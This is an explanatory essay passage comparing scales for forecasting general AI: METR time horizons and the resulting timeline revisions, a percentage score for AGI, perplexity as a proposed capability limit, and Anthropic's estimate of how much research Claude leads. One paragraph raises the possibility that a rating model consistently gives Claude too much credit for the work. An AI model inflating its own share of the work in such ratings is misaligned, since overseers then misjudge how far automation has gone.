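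The project's later model expresses these judgments in fewer numbers. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. The forecasters choose the time horizon such a system would need, estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon, and work out when companies will have that much.

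In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's revised data, added new models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

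That last change is an intuitive judgment of a new AI model within a quantitative forecast. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's pace. The total revision was roughly a year and a half. The real forecasting model is more complicated, so this is only a rough estimate of how much one impression can contribute.

Forecasters also have to judge the shape of the curve. Some think each doubling will take less time than the one before, since a system that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from METR's May figure, a one-year horizon then arrives in June 2028, instead of June 2029 with constant four-month doublings, and every finite horizon arrives before September 2029. For models released up to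 March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than an accelerating curve. But the two curves are hard to tell apart early on, and forecasters who accept all of METR's data still disagree about which to use.

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the second, and track how long the gain in speed takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They then extend the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. This method still requires choosing a final level, and METR's trial of programmers showed that people can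 badly misjudge the current speedup.

The forecast changed again in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI researcher better than any human would arrive before 2029. By November all of the forecasters expected one during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

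METR's estimate was itself largely a judgment. Much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

In another comparison, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. Progress can be slower than predicted on average and then accelerate beyond the prediction, so the results don't contradict each other. But the forecasters couldn't use a trend line to decide how much weight to give a broad set of measurements from 2025 and how much to give one recent assessment of one company.

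### A percentage score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built the scale on which GPT-5 scored 57%. The score looks much like an estimate of what fraction of the way to AGI a system has come, but it has a stated method. They took the scale's ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests, and weighted each at 10%. They define AGI as a score of 100% and leave out physical skills.

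| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

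*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article explaining the scale, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If "halfway" refers to time, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months at that rate, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

The scores for individual abilities make a constant rate of progress hard to believe. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. These abilities accounted for a third of the 30-point gain and can't add any more. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. If each ability's trend were extended separately, AI would never reach 100%, because those three show no progress. But two models are too few to establish a trend, either in the separate abilities or in the total.

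Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest in the middle and slowing near the top. If the total follows such a curve, with its log-odds rising at the same rate as between the two models, AI would reach 95% in August 2030 and 99% in October 2033. The curve never reaches 100%, so someone would have to decide which score is close enough.

Changing the weights also changes the date. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The table shows the dates that result from applying other weights to the same scores, assuming progress continues at a constant speed.

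| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Memory storage and speed left out | 30% | 68% | September 2027 |
| Memory storage 30%, the rest equal | 21% | 44% | May 2031 |
| Memory storage only | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

Someone might leave out speed because a slow but brilliant researcher would still be generally capable, and leave out memory storage because models can keep notes in files. Someone else might give memory storage extra weight because a worker who forgets everything each evening can't learn a job. The data don't determine which choice is right, and the two choices lead to dates more than three and a half years apart.

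The last row may be the right way to think about a bottleneck, though it is not a serious proposal for a scale. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall and zero on memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. If that comparison holds, improving the other nine abilities does little, and the time until AGI depends on how long the slowest ability takes to develop.

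Impressions can miss gaps in a model's memory because developers work around them. Developers give a model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, so that it doesn't have to remember anything from before. They also connect models to search engines to make up for unreliable recall. The system then seems to know the user's project, and the user may not notice the missing memory until the work lasts for weeks and no longer fits in the input.

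*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up ability scores, because a high score in one ability then makes up for a zero in another. It instead combines several kinds of average that penalise imbalance to different degrees. The paper used a slightly earlier version of GPT-5's ten scores, which gives about 24% on this measure and 58% as a simple average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would be zero because at least one of the scores is zero.

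A workaround might be good enough, though. People also write things down because they forget them, and an AI system with excellent notes might do a job well without storing memories in the way the human tests require. The bottleneck argument shows that a high total score can be compatible with a long wait for general capability, but the score does not show whether memory storage is such a bottleneck.

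GPT-5 reached the maximum mathematics score on this scale in 2025, so the famous conjectures that AI proved in 2026 could not raise the total. This fits the definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but someone using the score to follow progress would miss one of the year's largest advances.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the companies began to argue about a very different scale, one for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on such limits. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set them.

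A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

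Perplexity is useful for tracking progress because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it without human graders, and it usually falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. It has a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict what a writer will say next, but nobody knows exactly where that floor is.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

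The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models could have the same perplexity while only one can finish a day's programming work. If companies agreed to limit perplexity, they could keep increasing capability through reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. They could also game the limit simply by making a finished model slightly worse at predicting the chosen text while leaving its useful skills intact.

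Perplexity also lacks a meaningful human level for judging the distance to general AI. In 2022, even fairly small language models were already better than people at guessing the next word, though they were plainly not generally capable. Somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to AGI, or to a given degree of superiority over people, by comparing perplexity scores with what models at each level can do. That would require deciding which abilities matter, which a single number was supposed to avoid.

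### How much AI research AI leads

A company could instead measure how much of its own work AI has taken over. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure is closer to real work than an exam is, and it tracks AI research, which could speed up everything else.

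Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. A model had to judge whether Claude or a person led a piece of work, which can be hard when the person chose the problem and Claude did almost everything after that. Human raters would face the same difficulty, since people also disagree about who leads a joint project. But a model that tends to give Claude too much credit would do so thousands of times, and averaging over more work would not correct the error. Comparing a sample of the model's ratings with those of independent researchers would show how large the error is.

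The extrapolation again depends on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% in February reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% around the end of January 2027 and 99% around June. General AI would not necessarily arrive on any of these dates, since a company can automate its research before AI can do every other kind of cognitive work. The share could also stay below 100% long after AI could lead everything, because Anthropic may want people to stay in charge of some decisions.

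The share of work that AI leads also depends on which work a company does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents perform on different parts of research, and Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. If a company's work were 80% checks and 20% coding, agents with these success rates would complete 68% of it. If the proportions were reversed, they would complete 36%. A company could raise its figure just by running more experiments that need routine checks, which is natural when checking takes less effort.

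### What the scales leave to judgment

The table compares the four scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Where it saturates | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of tidy technical tasks that AI completes | Above 16 hours with METR's tasks of May 2026 | Which tasks to include, how reliable AI must be, what horizon is enough |
| AGI percentage | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Already at the maximum in mathematics and in reading and writing | Weights, grading, whether one ability can replace another |
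| Perplexity | Prediction of text | Near the unknown floor set by unpredictable text | Which text to use, what level matters |
| Share of research led by AI | Division of work inside one company | At 100%, or lower if people keep some decisions | What "leading" means, whether the ratings are right |

These judgments are narrower than Brockman's 70–80%, and other people can change one and recalculate the forecast, as they did with Cotra's. Some matter much more than others. If time horizons keep growing at a steady rate, raising the threshold from one year to three delays the forecast date by six to eleven months. Deciding whether long technical tasks resemble the rest of human work can change the date by decades, and measuring those tasks more precisely won't settle that question.

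METR is now trying to measure that resemblance. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at work requiring judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

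*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) takes a similar approach, testing six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of test scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Tests like these reintroduce expert opinion, because no program can decide whether an evaluation is useful or a report is good enough to publish. But the experts are judging finished work against a standard they apply in their own jobs, and several can grade it without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. Nobody can set up a blind comparison like that for an estimate of how far away AGI is.
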